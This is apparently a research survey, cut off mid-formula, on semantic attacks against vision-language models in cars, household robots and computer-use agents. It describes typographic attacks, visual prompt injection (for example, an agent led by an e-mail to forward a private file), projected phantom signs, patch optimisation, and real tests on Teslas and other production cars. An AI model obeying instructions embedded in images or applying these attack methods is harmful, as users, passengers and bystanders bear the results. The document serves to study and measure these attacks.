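# Semantic attacks on vision-language models in robots, vehicles and computer-use agents

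## How misleading images turn into wrong actions

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text or a label. For example, it can look at a photograph of a kitchen and answer a question about where the kettle is. Engineers build VLMs into household robots, drones, cars and programs that operate a computer, largely because they can handle objects and situations that nobody listed in advance.

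A semantic attack changes what a camera or screen shows and works through the meaning the model assigns to that change. The attacker may add a printed word, a sign phrased as an order or a picture of a road sign, and need not break into any software. The model's wrong answer causes harm only when some part of the machine acts on it, and where that happens differs a good deal between machines.

### From pixels to an answer

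Most current VLMs follow one template, which the survey *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025) divides into a visual encoder, a connector and a language model. The encoder turns the image into a series of small tiles, each represented by a list of numbers. (The literature calls these tiles patches, but they are unrelated to the adversarial patches discussed below.) The connector, often a small network, converts each list into the numerical format that the language model uses for tokens, the words and word fragments it processes. According to *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), the language model receives the converted tiles, joined to the user's question, as if they were word tokens. That work trained only the connector. It left the image encoder unchanged, along with the language model, which had learned from text alone.

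In *CHAI*, a study of signs that mislead drones and cars, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) write a vision-language model as $y = f_l(f_v(I), f_t(p))$. The image encoder $f_v$, which here includes the connector, processes the image $I$, and $f_t$ converts the user's text $p$ to numbers. The language model $f_l$ takes both results and produces the answer $y$.

A word on a sign enters through $f_v$ and a word from the user enters through $f_t$, but the language model $f_l$ receives both as the same kind of vectors. This design doesn't prevent the model from treating the sign's word as part of the user's request, so any ability to keep the two apart has to come from training.

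Some robots use CLIP, which is simpler than a full vision-language model because it has no language model to write answers. It consists of an image encoder and a text encoder trained together on 400 million captioned pictures. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) explains that training pushed matching pictures and texts close together and mismatched ones apart, producing a joint embedding, a numerical space shared by both. To label an object, the system compares the picture's position in that space with the positions of phrases such as "a photo of a cup" and picks the nearest. Any phrase can serve as a label without retraining. However, writing inside the picture can shift its position towards the written word, so CLIP can label an object by the writing on it.

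### Where the answer becomes an action

In the simulated household robot that Iranmanesh and Liu tested, a detector draws a box around each object, CLIP can override the detector's label for it, and the robot stores the result at that spot in a three-dimensional map. If a misleading sticker causes CLIP to label something else "cup", the robot stores that error in the map. When the planner later looks up "cup", it sends the robot to a place where there is no cup. This may happen long after the sticker has left the camera's view.

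Driving models often put a short phrase between the image and the path. *OccVLA* (2025) picks from a fixed set of phrases that combine a speed command (maintain speed, accelerate or decelerate) with a direction such as go straight, turn left or stop. A lightweight network then converts the phrase into the car's positions over the next three seconds, and this step turns a misread scene into a movement. *DriveMA* (2026) works in the same order, but its path depends on the camera input as well as the phrase. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "dual system" for designs that separate the parts further. In these, the VLM only guides a separate planner, which can enforce its own physical limits and safety constraints even when the VLM's phrase is wrong.

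It is unclear whether a model's stated decision controls the car's path. Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026), in *Commit2Drive*, compared stated decisions with planned paths on Bench2Drive, a benchmark that runs in a driving simulator. In an existing model, MindDrive, the two contradicted each other on the vast majority of frames. A misleading sign can therefore change the stated decision without changing the path, and the path can go wrong while the stated decision stays right. An experiment that scores only the stated decision may therefore overstate or understate the danger. Zhang and colleagues trained their own model to make the path follow the decision, which cut the contradictions to 1.8% of frames. This helps people understand why the car is braking, but presumably it also makes a misled decision more likely to change the car's path, unless the model's own detections, of a red light for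 instance, rule that decision out first.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) builds on a VLM but outputs movements, such as a gripper motion or a driving path. The driving models above count as VLAs because they end in a path, but a VLA for a robot arm can skip the intermediate phrase. *OpenVLA* (2024) divides each dimension of movement into 256 intervals and gives each interval its own token, overwriting the 256 least-used tokens in the language model's vocabulary. In *LLaDA-VLA* (2025), one time step takes seven tokens: three for the change in position, three for rotation and one for whether the gripper is open or closed. The model predicts several time steps together. *Embodied Operators and Benchmarking* (2026) describes another well-known model, π0, which generates continuous motion from random noise instead of using action tokens. In both designs, a wrong output is already a wrong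 movement, with no label or sentence in between for a person or a rule to check.

A computer-use agent is an AI system that reads screenshots and acts by clicking and typing. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Computer use tool*, describes a loop in which the model receives a screenshot and replies with an action, such as a left click at given pixel coordinates. The developer's application performs the action and returns the result, usually with a new screenshot. If the model misreads a screenshot, the error becomes a wrong action when the application performs it, so the application is the natural place for a check. But the model can return several actions in one reply, and a batch of clicks and keystrokes may complete a whole transaction before anyone reviews it. The documentation therefore tells developers who want human confirmation to ask for it before each action.

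In all of these systems, an action changes the next image. A car that brakes for a false sign on one frame may recover on the next, or it may already have stopped in a live lane. Only a closed-loop test, in which the model's outputs move the system and change what it sees, can show which of these happens. Tests on still photographs require far fewer resources, but they measure only the model's response to each image.

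### Four kinds of attack

A typographic attack uses visible text to make a model misidentify what it sees. For example, a label reading "bottle" on a coffee cup could make the model report a bottle.

Visual prompt injection also uses visible text, but the model follows the text as an instruction, even though it comes from the scene and not from the user. For example, an agent asked to summarise an inbox opens an e-mail containing a request to forward a private file, and forwards the file.

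In a concept-level attack, an ordinary-looking picture, object or context evokes the wrong concept in the model, without needing any written text. For example, a van has a life-size photograph of a cyclist on its rear doors, and the car behind brakes because it mistakes the photograph for a real cyclist.

An adversarial patch is a printable pattern, confined to one area of the view, whose pixels an attacker has optimised to cause an error. The standard example is from *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017). They photographed a banana on a table, and an image classifier labelled it "banana" with 97% confidence. When they laid a colourful sticker beside the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. As a control, they also pasted a plain picture of a toaster into test images, and it worked far less well than the optimised pattern. The control was a concept-level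 attack in this report's terms, so the patch's effect on those classifiers came mostly from optimisation. The result may not carry over to VLMs, because the classifiers had no language component and a plain picture or word can carry more meaning for a VLM.

These types of attack overlap. A poster with a photograph of a stop sign evokes a concept, but it also displays a word that is an order. "Road closed" describes a road, but drivers treat it as an instruction. A typographic attack makes the model wrong about what a thing is, whereas an injection makes it wrong about whose orders count. This distinction is harder to apply on a road, where a car cannot defend itself by ignoring all text because it is supposed to obey some of the writing it passes.

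Patches and text also overlap. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, optimised patches separately against conventional object detectors and against VLMs. The detector patches were fine, busy patterns, while the VLM patches contained shapes that resemble writing. Burbano and colleagues use readable signs but let a search program choose the wording and colours, so optimisation alone does not make something a patch. A patch that evokes "toaster" works through meaning, but one that only scrambles a robot arm's motion may not, and is mainly useful here as a comparison.

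### What the attacker knows and can touch

A threat model specifies what the attacker knows about the system and which parts of the world the attacker controls. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a white-box attack as one where the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to send the model queries and see its answers. Grey-box attacks fall in between. Few real attackers have white-box access to a commercial system, but researchers assume it to find out how bad the worst case is.

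Researchers use "black-box" for attackers with different amounts of knowledge. Burbano and colleagues use it for an attacker who can query the target model and knows its task and its system prompt, the operator's standing instructions. That attacker would arguably count as grey-box under NIST's definitions. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of injections against computer-use agents, uses the term for an attacker who knows neither the user's request nor how the agent works, and who leaves messages where agents are likely to encounter them.

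The attacker usually has only limited access. Burbano and colleagues assume an attacker who can place a sign in the camera's view but cannot touch the vehicle or tamper with the video feed. Iranmanesh and Liu assume a visitor with a printed sticker, brief access to the house and a rough idea of what people ask the robot to fetch. Against computer-use agents, the attacker can use an e-mail, a chat message or their own shop page without breaching the platform.

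An attacker without access to the target can optimise an attack against another model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on a model, scene or task it was not optimised for. Brown and colleagues tested transfer by training a patch on four classifiers and trying it on a fifth. In an adaptive attack, the attacker optimises against the specific model or defence being tested. Testing a defence only against older attacks is not a hard test.

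### How a patch survives a moving camera

A pattern that fools a model in one exact photograph tends to stop working when the camera moves or the light changes. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by moving those changes into the optimisation. The attacker no longer looks for pixels that work in a single picture, but for pixels that work on average over many random versions of it. They called the method expectation over transformation. For a patch, Brown and colleagues write it as

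$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid A(p,x,l,t))\big]$$

where $p$ is the patch, $x$ a random background image, $l$ a random location in it and $t$ a random transformation, such as a change of angle, size or light. $A$ pastes the transformed patch into the image, $\hat{y}$ is the answer the attacker wants, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over all the random draws. The formula picks the patch for which the wanted answer is, on average, most probable (strictly, for which the logarithm of its probability is highest).

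A computer optimises the patch in small steps. It picks some scenes, angles, sizes and brightness levels at random and pastes the patch into the scenes with those settings. It then calculates which slight colour change to each pixel of the patch would make the attacker's intended answer more likely, makes those changes, and repeats the process with a new random selection. Calculating the changes requires access to the model's internals, so this form of the method is white-box.

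Adversarial attacks can work on real objects. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a surface optimised to mislead an image classifier, then took 100 photographs of it from many viewpoints. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 of them, although it had correctly classified an unaltered printed turtle every time.

The average covers only the changes that the attacker thought to include. Athalye and colleagues found that covering a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger change to the object, which makes the attack easier for people to notice. The range is therefore worth checking in any experiment. Liang and colleagues, for instance, rotated their patches by up to 20 degrees either way and varied the brightness by 10%. They pasted every patch in digitally and did not test printed ones; "physical" in their title refers to the kind of attack they have in mind.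 Their results are therefore weaker evidence of how the attack would work on a street than the turtle photographs are of how an attack works on a tabletop.

### Reading a success rate

The attack success rate is the share of trials that end in the attacker's outcome. It sounds simple, and it goes wrong easily.

Take an invented case. A delivery robot should stop at a crossing. In 100 runs past a blank sign it fails to stop 30 times, perhaps because the board hides part of the crossing. The experimenters repeat the same 100 runs with the attack sign, and it fails 60 times. If the 30 runs that failed with the blank sign all fail again, the counts look like this:

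| | Fails with attack sign | Stops with attack sign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails with blank sign | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Stops with blank sign | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The raw success rate is 60%, but half of the failures it counts would have happened with an empty board. Subtracting the control's failure rate leaves the 30 percentage points that the attack's content added. The third option counts only the 70 runs that passed the control. The attack broke 30 of them, or 43%.

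Liang and colleagues prefer this last figure, which they call the conditional attack success rate. Their control is a plain grey square of the same size as the patch. They argue that raw rates include failures that any obstruction would cause, while subtraction can understate the attack's effect when the control already fails often. For the robot, even an attack that caused 100 failures out of 100 would score only 70 points after subtraction.

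The conditional figure also has a weakness, because it depends on which runs fail. If the 60 failures had included none of the original 30, the rate would be 60 out of 70, or 86%, with the same totals. VLMs can also give different answers to the same input. Suppose the robot's 30 failures were pure chance, with every run having a 30% risk of failure. Repeating the blank-sign test on the 70 good runs would then produce about 21 failures, so the blank sign would appear to have a 30% attack success rate. Liang and colleagues avoid most of this problem by having their VLMs always output the most probable token. If a system keeps its randomness, the blank-sign control needs to be repeated too.

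The definition of success matters as much as the control. The classifier labelled the printed turtle a rifle in 82% of photographs and some other wrong thing in another 16%, so the attack's success rate was 82% if the attacker wanted a rifle and 98% if any error would do. Cao and colleagues report separately how often their agents attempted the malicious task and how often they completed it. A high attempt rate with a low completion rate suggests that the agents failed through lack of skill rather than caution.

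All this makes it risky to compare percentages from different studies. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for such comparisons. The rates must estimate comparable quantities, with the same kind of attacker and the same definition of success, and the person or system judging success must be accurate. The paper deals mainly with jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot to comply with harmful requests, but the conditions apply equally to signs and patches. The number of tries is easy to miss. An attack that works one time in ten reaches about 65% if the experimenters allow ten independent tries and count any hit as a success.

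## Altered, pictured and projected signs tested on production cars

Cars could recognise road signs long before any had a VLM. A conventional driver-assistance system uses a camera behind the windscreen and a neural network trained to recognise a fixed list of things, such as speed-limit signs, stop signs and pedestrians. The network has no language model, so it can't follow instructions written on a wall, but an attacker can still alter a real sign or show the camera a false one. Researchers have tried both on production cars. So far, it looks easier to make a car detect a nonexistent sign than to hide a real one from it.

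### A strip of tape on a speed-limit sign

Nir Morgulis and colleagues printed speed-limit signs with optimised changes tuned to be less noticeable to people. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), they reported that the signs consistently misled a commercial car's camera system in real driving conditions.

The security company McAfee published a better-known test in 2020. Its team used a 2016 Tesla Model S and a 2016 Model X, whose cameras came from Mobileye, a large supplier of driver-assistance systems, and ran on its EyeQ3 chip. The team had first optimised stickers against image classifiers in the laboratory. When they put these stickers on a 35 mph sign in front of a Tesla, the attack also worked on the car almost at once, and its display showed 85. They then removed stickers to find out when the attack would fail, and eventually needed only one piece of black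 electrical tape, about two inches long, which extended the middle of the 3.

So the optimisation was unnecessary. The tape changed the shape of a digit, which makes this closer to a typographic attack than an adversarial patch. Many people who looked at the sign didn't realise anyone had altered it.

The misreading could also make the car accelerate, because Tesla's cruise control could take its target speed from the sign reader. This required the driver to switch on cruise control with a double tap of the lever. When the driver did so, the car accelerated towards 85 mph, and the driver braked well before it reached that speed. McAfee described the misreading as highly reproducible, but its report gave no overall success rate. Fortune (2020) quoted Povolny, one of the researchers, as calling a real attack "quite improbable" until cars are truly autonomous.

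McAfee told Tesla and Mobileye about the problem in autumn 2019. Both thanked the researchers, but neither announced plans to fix the cars already on the road. Mobileye said its newer cameras handled such signs correctly, and the tape did not affect a 2020 car with the latest version in what McAfee called very limited testing. Tesla had already stopped using Mobileye's cameras, and its newest cars at that time did not appear to read speed-limit signs.

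### Projected pedestrians and half-second stop signs

Ben Nassi and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel left real signs alone and used concept-level attacks: they showed cars ordinary pictures of signs and people. An early version, *MobilBye* (2019), used a projector on a drone to show false traffic signs to a Mobileye system. *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020) extended the tests to a Tesla Model X with two generations of Tesla's own hardware, HW 2.5 and HW 3. (ADAS stands for advanced driver-assistance system.)

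The Tesla braked when the researchers projected a human figure onto the road, and the Mobileye 630, a driver-alert device, reported a projected road sign as real. The Tesla also followed projected lane markings towards the oncoming lane, as Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By 'Phantom' Images* described. The driver then braked and took over, as Tesla expects drivers to do. Ben-Gurion University's *How a $300 projector can fool Tesla's Autopilot*, a reprint of an Ars Technica article, argued on these grounds that the car had mostly responded reasonably. That argument depends on the driver paying attention, and the same article cites a 2019 survey in which nearly half of the drivers thought it safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot on.

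The projections worked at night, when the car's camera could detect them, but a screen does not need darkness. In *Demo*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021) inserted a stop sign into nine consecutive frames of a McDonald's advertisement, about half a second. They played the advertisement on a 42-inch television in the middle of a campus road, as a stand-in for a digital billboard, and the Tesla stopped abruptly. According to Ben-Gurion University's *Split-Second 'Phantom' Images Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot*, a reprint of a WIRED report, 0.42 seconds was enough to mislead the Tesla reliably, and an eighth of a second was enough for the Mobileye device.

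An attacker may not need a screen to display a false sign. *bAdvertisement* (2022) describes a printed advertisement containing a disguised traffic sign that a Mobileye 630 PRO detected as real. It also shows a Tesla mistaking a Burger King sign for a stop sign and the moon for a yellow traffic light. Because such errors happen without an attacker, an experiment with altered advertisements needs unaltered ones as a control.

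Mobileye and Tesla disputed that there was anything to fix. According to the researchers, Mobileye replied that its system "saw an image of a street sign" and was right to accept it. That fairly describes what the network had learned to do, since nobody had trained it to tell a sign from a picture of one. The researchers called this a fundamental flaw in such models, not a security vulnerability. Tesla first declined to comment because the researchers had switched on experimental stop-sign code, which later disappeared from its software. The researchers answered that the braking for a pedestrian and the steering into the oncoming lane did not depend on that code. After the billboard tests, Tesla replied that Autopilot is only for fully attentive drivers with their hands on the wheel.

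The Tesla also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which should have found no pedestrian. Nassi and colleagues report that the car relied on the camera when its sensors disagreed. Nassi told WIRED that this was a "better safe than sorry" choice, because a car that ignores every hazard missed by one sensor will sometimes hit a real obstacle. Charlie Miller, then at the self-driving company Cruise, objected that most truly autonomous cars carry lidar, which measures distances with laser light and would have defeated the attack.

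Miller's objection seems stronger for the pedestrian than for the sign, because a projected person has no body for a laser to hit. A billboard, however, is a flat board like a real stop sign, so the car would also have to compare the board's size and position with those of a normal sign. The researchers didn't test cars with lidar, but they built a camera-only detector in which four small networks analyze an object's light, context, surface and depth. In their evaluation, it caught 99.4% of phantoms and rejected no real objects.

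### Stickers meant to hide a sign

These demonstrations involved only a few vehicles. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they said only that the cars were among five models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

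Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the cars. In these attacks, stickers on a real sign are meant to stop the system from detecting it. They chose three methods, RP₂, SIB and FTE, because earlier papers had shown each of them transferring between models in the physical world. None of the earlier teams had released code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks. On the models used in the original papers, the rebuilt RP₂ and FTE came within three percentage points of the published success rates, and the rebuilt SIB succeeded more often than the published version (84.5% against 60.5%). Poor reimplementation is therefore unlikely to explain the results on the cars.

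The team optimised each attack against two public object detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave six sticker patterns for each sign. They then drove at 5 mph towards a stop sign or a 25 mph sign on the roof of a car park, in bright sunshine, three times per pattern. They counted an attack as successful if the dashboard did not show a stop sign before the car passed it, or a speed-limit sign as the car passed it. The test did not measure whether the car failed to brake.

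| Car and function | Missed the unaltered sign | Patterns that hid the sign | Kept a sign in memory for 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1, stop sign | 0 of 3 runs | 0 of 6 | No |
| C2, stop sign | 0 of 3 runs | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| C2, speed limit | 0 of 3 runs | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C3, speed limit | 0 of 3 runs | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4, speed limit | 0 of 3 runs | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Only two of the 30 combinations (6.7%) worked, whereas the original papers had reported an average transfer rate of 51.6% between academic models. The two successful attacks were RP₂ optimised on Faster R-CNN and SIB optimised on YOLO v5. Both worked against the stop-sign function of one car, C2, in all three runs. The published rates were a poor predictor of which attacks would work. RP₂ succeeded despite having the lowest reported transfer rate, 18.9%. FTE had the highest, 89.8%, and had fooled an unnamed commercial car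 in its original paper, but it failed against all four cars here.

Each combination was tested only three times. An attack that works half the time will fail all three runs in one case out of eight, so a few of the 28 failures may be attacks that sometimes work. Wang and colleagues argue that more runs would probably not have changed the outcome, since the runs of each combination always agreed and each approach gives the car several opportunities to detect the sign. That is reasonable for the overall pattern, but less convincing for any single combination. The controls were also unaltered signs, without a plain sticker of the same size, so part of the effect on C2 could come from covering up the sign. However, four other patterns left the same function working, which is evidence against this.

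The paper estimates that its results cover at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts all sales of five brands, but the team tested only one model each from four of them, so the study is better treated as good evidence about four cars.

### How sign memory changes the attacker's task

Wang and colleagues suspected that part of the gap came from how the cars store signs. To check, they parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, and hid the sign for up to a minute. They then drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most, but these cars apparently stored the sign with its location until they had passed that spot.

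With this kind of memory, an attack that hides a sign has to work during the car's whole approach, because one clear view is enough for the car to store the sign. An attack that creates a false sign has to work only once.

In an invented example, a car can see a sign from 40 metres away, drives towards it at 10 metres per second and needs one second to store what it sees, so it has four chances to store the sign. If stickers hide the sign with 80% probability in each second, and the chances are independent, they hide it for the whole approach with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. If a false sign registers with only 20% probability in each second, the car misses it all four times with the same 41% probability, so the false sign succeeds about 59% of the time, more often than the stickers do, despite being less likely to work in any one second.

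More generally, let $f_j$ be the attack's success rate in stretch $j$ of the approach. Then

$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j, \qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1 - f_j), \qquad m = \frac{d}{vt}$$

where $d$ is the distance from which the car can detect the sign, $v$ is its speed and $t$ is the time it needs to store a sign. A slower car has more stretches. If the car in the example drives at half the speed, it gets eight chances, the stickers hide the sign only 17% of the time, and the false sign succeeds 83% of the time.

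For safety, the cars in the car-park test had to drive at 5 mph, which gave them far more time to recognise the sign than they would have on a road. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at that speed, compared with about three seconds at 35 mph. The 6.7% figure may therefore understate how often the same stickers would work in traffic.

Earlier studies usually averaged an attack's success over all camera frames, which hides the distances at which it rarely works. Wang and colleagues photographed printed RP₂ stickers outdoors and ran the images through the model the attack had been optimised on. The stickers hid the stop sign in every frame at 25 to 30 metres but in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres. The average success rate over all distances was 56.8%, but it fell to 6.6% when the calculation included the car's memory of signs it had already detected. The same change lowered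 the three attacks' average success rate on six other academic models from 39.1% to 12.6%.

Memory can also reverse which attack looks more effective. One version of SIB hides signs and another creates false ones. Counted by frames on the original model, the hiding version looked about three times as effective. With memory, the hiding version succeeded 45.1% of the time and the creating version 87.6%. On other models, the figures were 12.4% and 64.2%.

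These figures come from calculations, not tests on cars, and probably exaggerate the difference. Multiplying the rates assumes that success in one second is independent of success in the next, but the sticker, the light and the camera stay the same throughout an approach. If stickers that work in the first second nearly always keep working, the 80% attack in the example would succeed close to 80% of the time, and the false sign closer to 20%.

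Memory cannot explain all of the failures either. C1, the only car without memory, resisted all six patterns, and both successful attacks were against a car that had it. The scoring may have helped C1, because a stop sign may have counted as recognised if it appeared on the dashboard at any time before the car passed the sign. Differences between the public detectors and the manufacturers' own models are another likely cause, but the commercial models are secret, and Wang and colleagues could only speculate about why C2's stop-sign function was so much weaker than the rest.

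The memory experiment fits the billboard tests well. A sign visible for one second still affected three current cars a minute after it had gone, so a picture that appears briefly in an advertisement could have a lasting effect. However, Wang and colleagues did not test false signs on the cars, and nobody has shown that the Tesla and Mobileye systems from 2020 stored signs this way. For an altered sign such as McAfee's, the outcome would depend on whether a later, correct reading replaces the stored one.

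### Production vehicles with a VLM or VLA

None of the attacks above targeted a car known to run a VLM, so their success rates apply to older kinds of perception systems. Many cars on the road now run VLMs, in different roles.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two components that work side by side in the company's driverless taxis. One combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. The other is a VLM, trained with Google's Gemini, that uses camera data to interpret rare situations. If a vehicle is burning on the road ahead, for example, the lanes may be physically clear, but the VLM can prompt the car to take another route or turn around. A third component plans a path from both outputs, and a separate layer checks that path before the car follows it. The full model is too large for a vehicle, so the cars run smaller versions with a similar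 structure.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the VLM's contributions "hints" and says that VLMs are too slow for real-time control and have too little spatial awareness on their own. The cars carry detailed maps, which could expose a false permanent sign. Maps help less with temporary signs, which Waymo lists among the things its cars must process live.

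The Chinese carmaker XPENG gives its model a much larger role. XPENG (2026) says that its VLA 2.0 goes directly from vision to driving actions, without translating the scene into language, and relies less on detailed maps and fixed rules. Pandaily's *2026 XPeng P7+ and G7 Get Major Refresh* (2025) reported that the system would be standard on the 2026 P7+ and on a version of the G7. A human driver must still supervise it. Volkswagen is the system's first outside customer in China, and XPENG plans to deliver it worldwide from 2027. The company is also testing a robotaxi. S&P Global's *Xpeng unveils mass-produced Level 4 robo-taxi built on GX platform in Guangzhou* describes the model in that vehicle as "pure vision", which would leave it without lidar or radar data to check against the camera images.

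Another Chinese carmaker, Li Auto, launched two electric cars in the second half of 2025, the i8 and i6, with its own VLA as standard for assisted driving. According to Internet Info Agency's *Li Auto Launches Maha VLA 2.0 and OTA 8.6 on September 10* (2026), in September 2026 it began sending a second-generation VLA to nearly a million users whose cars it had already delivered. Li Auto has also presented a model, MindVLA-o1, which, according to Internet Info Agency (2026), combines camera and lidar data.

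Manufacturers' descriptions do not always make clear whether a car belongs on this list. Mercedes-Benz's *MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO* describes a system that assists the driver through city traffic with ten cameras, five radars and twelve ultrasonic sensors. The system is available in China and due in Germany and the United States in the first half of 2027. Mercedes-Benz names several AI partners but does not mention a VLM or VLA.

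A model with broad knowledge of the world might recognise that a stop sign inside a hamburger advertisement is only a picture. Neither Waymo, in its two accounts, nor XPENG, in its announcement, gives a figure for how often its model gets this right. Waymo also checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws, but this may not catch a mistake, because a needless stop or detour could satisfy both.

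## Printed labels that make a household robot fetch the wrong object

If a household robot uses CLIP to recognise objects, a printed word can determine what it picks up, even though the robot rarely needs to read anything to find a cup. Researchers have known since 2021 that writing misleads CLIP. In 2026, Iranmanesh and Liu traced this error through a simulated robot, from a sticker on a table to the robot grasping the wrong object.

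### Why a written word can outweigh the object

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, examined individual units inside an early CLIP model and found that many responded to an idea in whatever form it appeared. According to OpenAI, CLIP's developer, one responded to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Another responded to piggy banks and to a row of dollar signs, so the researchers could make CLIP label a dog as a piggy bank by adding dollar signs to the photograph. The Decoder also describes CLIP identifying an apple as an iPod because of a handwritten note that read "iPod".

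CLIP's training probably explains this. The model learns to match pictures with their captions, and the caption of a photographed shop front often repeats the name over the door, so reading the name helps with the match. Nothing in the task teaches the model that an apple's shape is stronger evidence of what it is than a word on a note.

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, found where in the network the word takes effect. The CLIP models they studied process a picture as tiles plus one extra entry, the class token, which gathers information from the tiles and becomes the picture's position in the joint embedding. They wrote wrong names on photographs and, after each layer, trained one simple classifier to recover the object from the class token and another to recover the word. Information about the object built up gradually, while the word was hard to recover in the early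 layers and abruptly became readable in the second half of the network. By the last layer, the classifier recovered the word more than 99% of the time in every model.

Attention heads are the parts of the model that move information from the tiles to the class token. A small set of them, at most 10.1% of the heads in any model, was enough to account for much of the effect. The written word influenced the label less when Hufe and colleagues made these heads draw less on the tiles, and more when they made them draw more. The heads therefore help cause the error, which is why some defences switch them off. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of specialisation with a different method. Some heads contained features that responded to pictures with little in common except similar lettering.

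*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) measured how much real handwritten words reduce models' accuracy. Nine people took 1,162 photographs of everyday objects, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated word on it. The team made control pictures by painting over the word in the note's colour, so any difference in results came from the word and not the note. Each model had to choose between the name of the object and the word on the note.

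The team tested 99 CLIP-type encoders. (The paper calls them vision-language models, but they have no language model.) The notes lowered their accuracy by 26 percentage points on average, though the drop varied widely. Thirteen of the encoders recognised only 73% to 91% of the objects in the control pictures and lost almost no accuracy when the notes were present, perhaps because they had never learned to read well. Without those thirteen, the average drop would be about 30 points.

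| Model | Correct with the word painted over | Correct with the word visible |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14-336 (OpenAI's original) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| SigLIP B/16 | 99.2% | 81.4% |
| LLaVA 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

The original CLIP model scored 33.9%, while random guessing between the two options would score 50%. The model chose the written word in about two out of three pictures. Larger notes lowered accuracy more than smaller ones.

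### Newer encoders and larger language models

Newer encoders can be much less vulnerable, though not immune. SigLIP, a later encoder with a different training objective, lost 18 points, while the original CLIP model lost 65. Westerhoff and colleagues found no clear relation between an encoder's size and how many points it lost, but changing one architecture's training data raised its score under attack from 68% to 92%.

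*Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested five sizes of CLIP on photographs to which an image editor had added misleading words in a realistic style. The models labelled 55% to 62% of these pictures correctly, compared with roughly 75% to 85% of the unedited ones. The largest model did best but still chose the written word for 31% of the edited pictures. Some newer designs, such as the one in *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026), let the user tell the encoder to ignore text.

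Adding a language model behind the encoder makes more of a difference. All the LLaVA models in SCAM use the original CLIP encoder, which scored 33.9% on its own, yet the 34-billion-parameter version scored 84.9%. The encoder's output must therefore still contain information about the object that a good enough language model can use. Such models also usually receive all the tiles, not only a class token. Accuracy doesn't improve steadily with model size, since the 13-billion version did no better than the 7-billion one. Adding a warning about typographic attacks to the question made little difference.

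A single unrelated word on a sticky note is a fairly crude attack, however. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-4.1-mini. The models answered 78.7% to 99.1% of questions correctly on SCAM's handwritten notes, but only 4.5% to 54.8% on another benchmark, where a VLM had written misleading text to suit each picture. Hard questions are unlikely to explain most of this gap, because in a mixed sample of 600 pictures from three benchmarks, two of the models averaged 88.9% without the misleading text and 57.1% with it.

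Training a robot's model to ignore all writing would create a different problem, because a robot asked for the paprika has to read the jars. *Read or Ignore?* (2025) tested the ability to read text and the ability to ignore it on the same scenes, and found that recent models and defences fail to balance the two.

The robot in the next experiment recognizes objects with a CLIP encoder and a threshold. Progress in language models is irrelevant here because the recognition stage has no language model that could detect that the "cup" is a piece of paper.

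### From the sticker to the grasp

Iranmanesh and Liu used HomeRobot, a benchmark in which a simulated robot searches a furnished home for an object, picks it up and puts it in a given place. Each run, called an episode, has its own home, object and starting position. The researchers left the real object where it was and put one sticker with its name on a flat surface along the robot's expected route, closer to the start than the object was.

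As the robot moves, a detector called DETIC draws a box around each thing it finds, including the sticker, and supplies an outline, a position in depth and a provisional label. The system cuts out the contents of each box, and CLIP compares this crop with the name of the requested object. The result is a cosine similarity,

$$s_i = \frac{v_i \cdot t}{\lVert v_i \rVert \, \lVert t \rVert}$$

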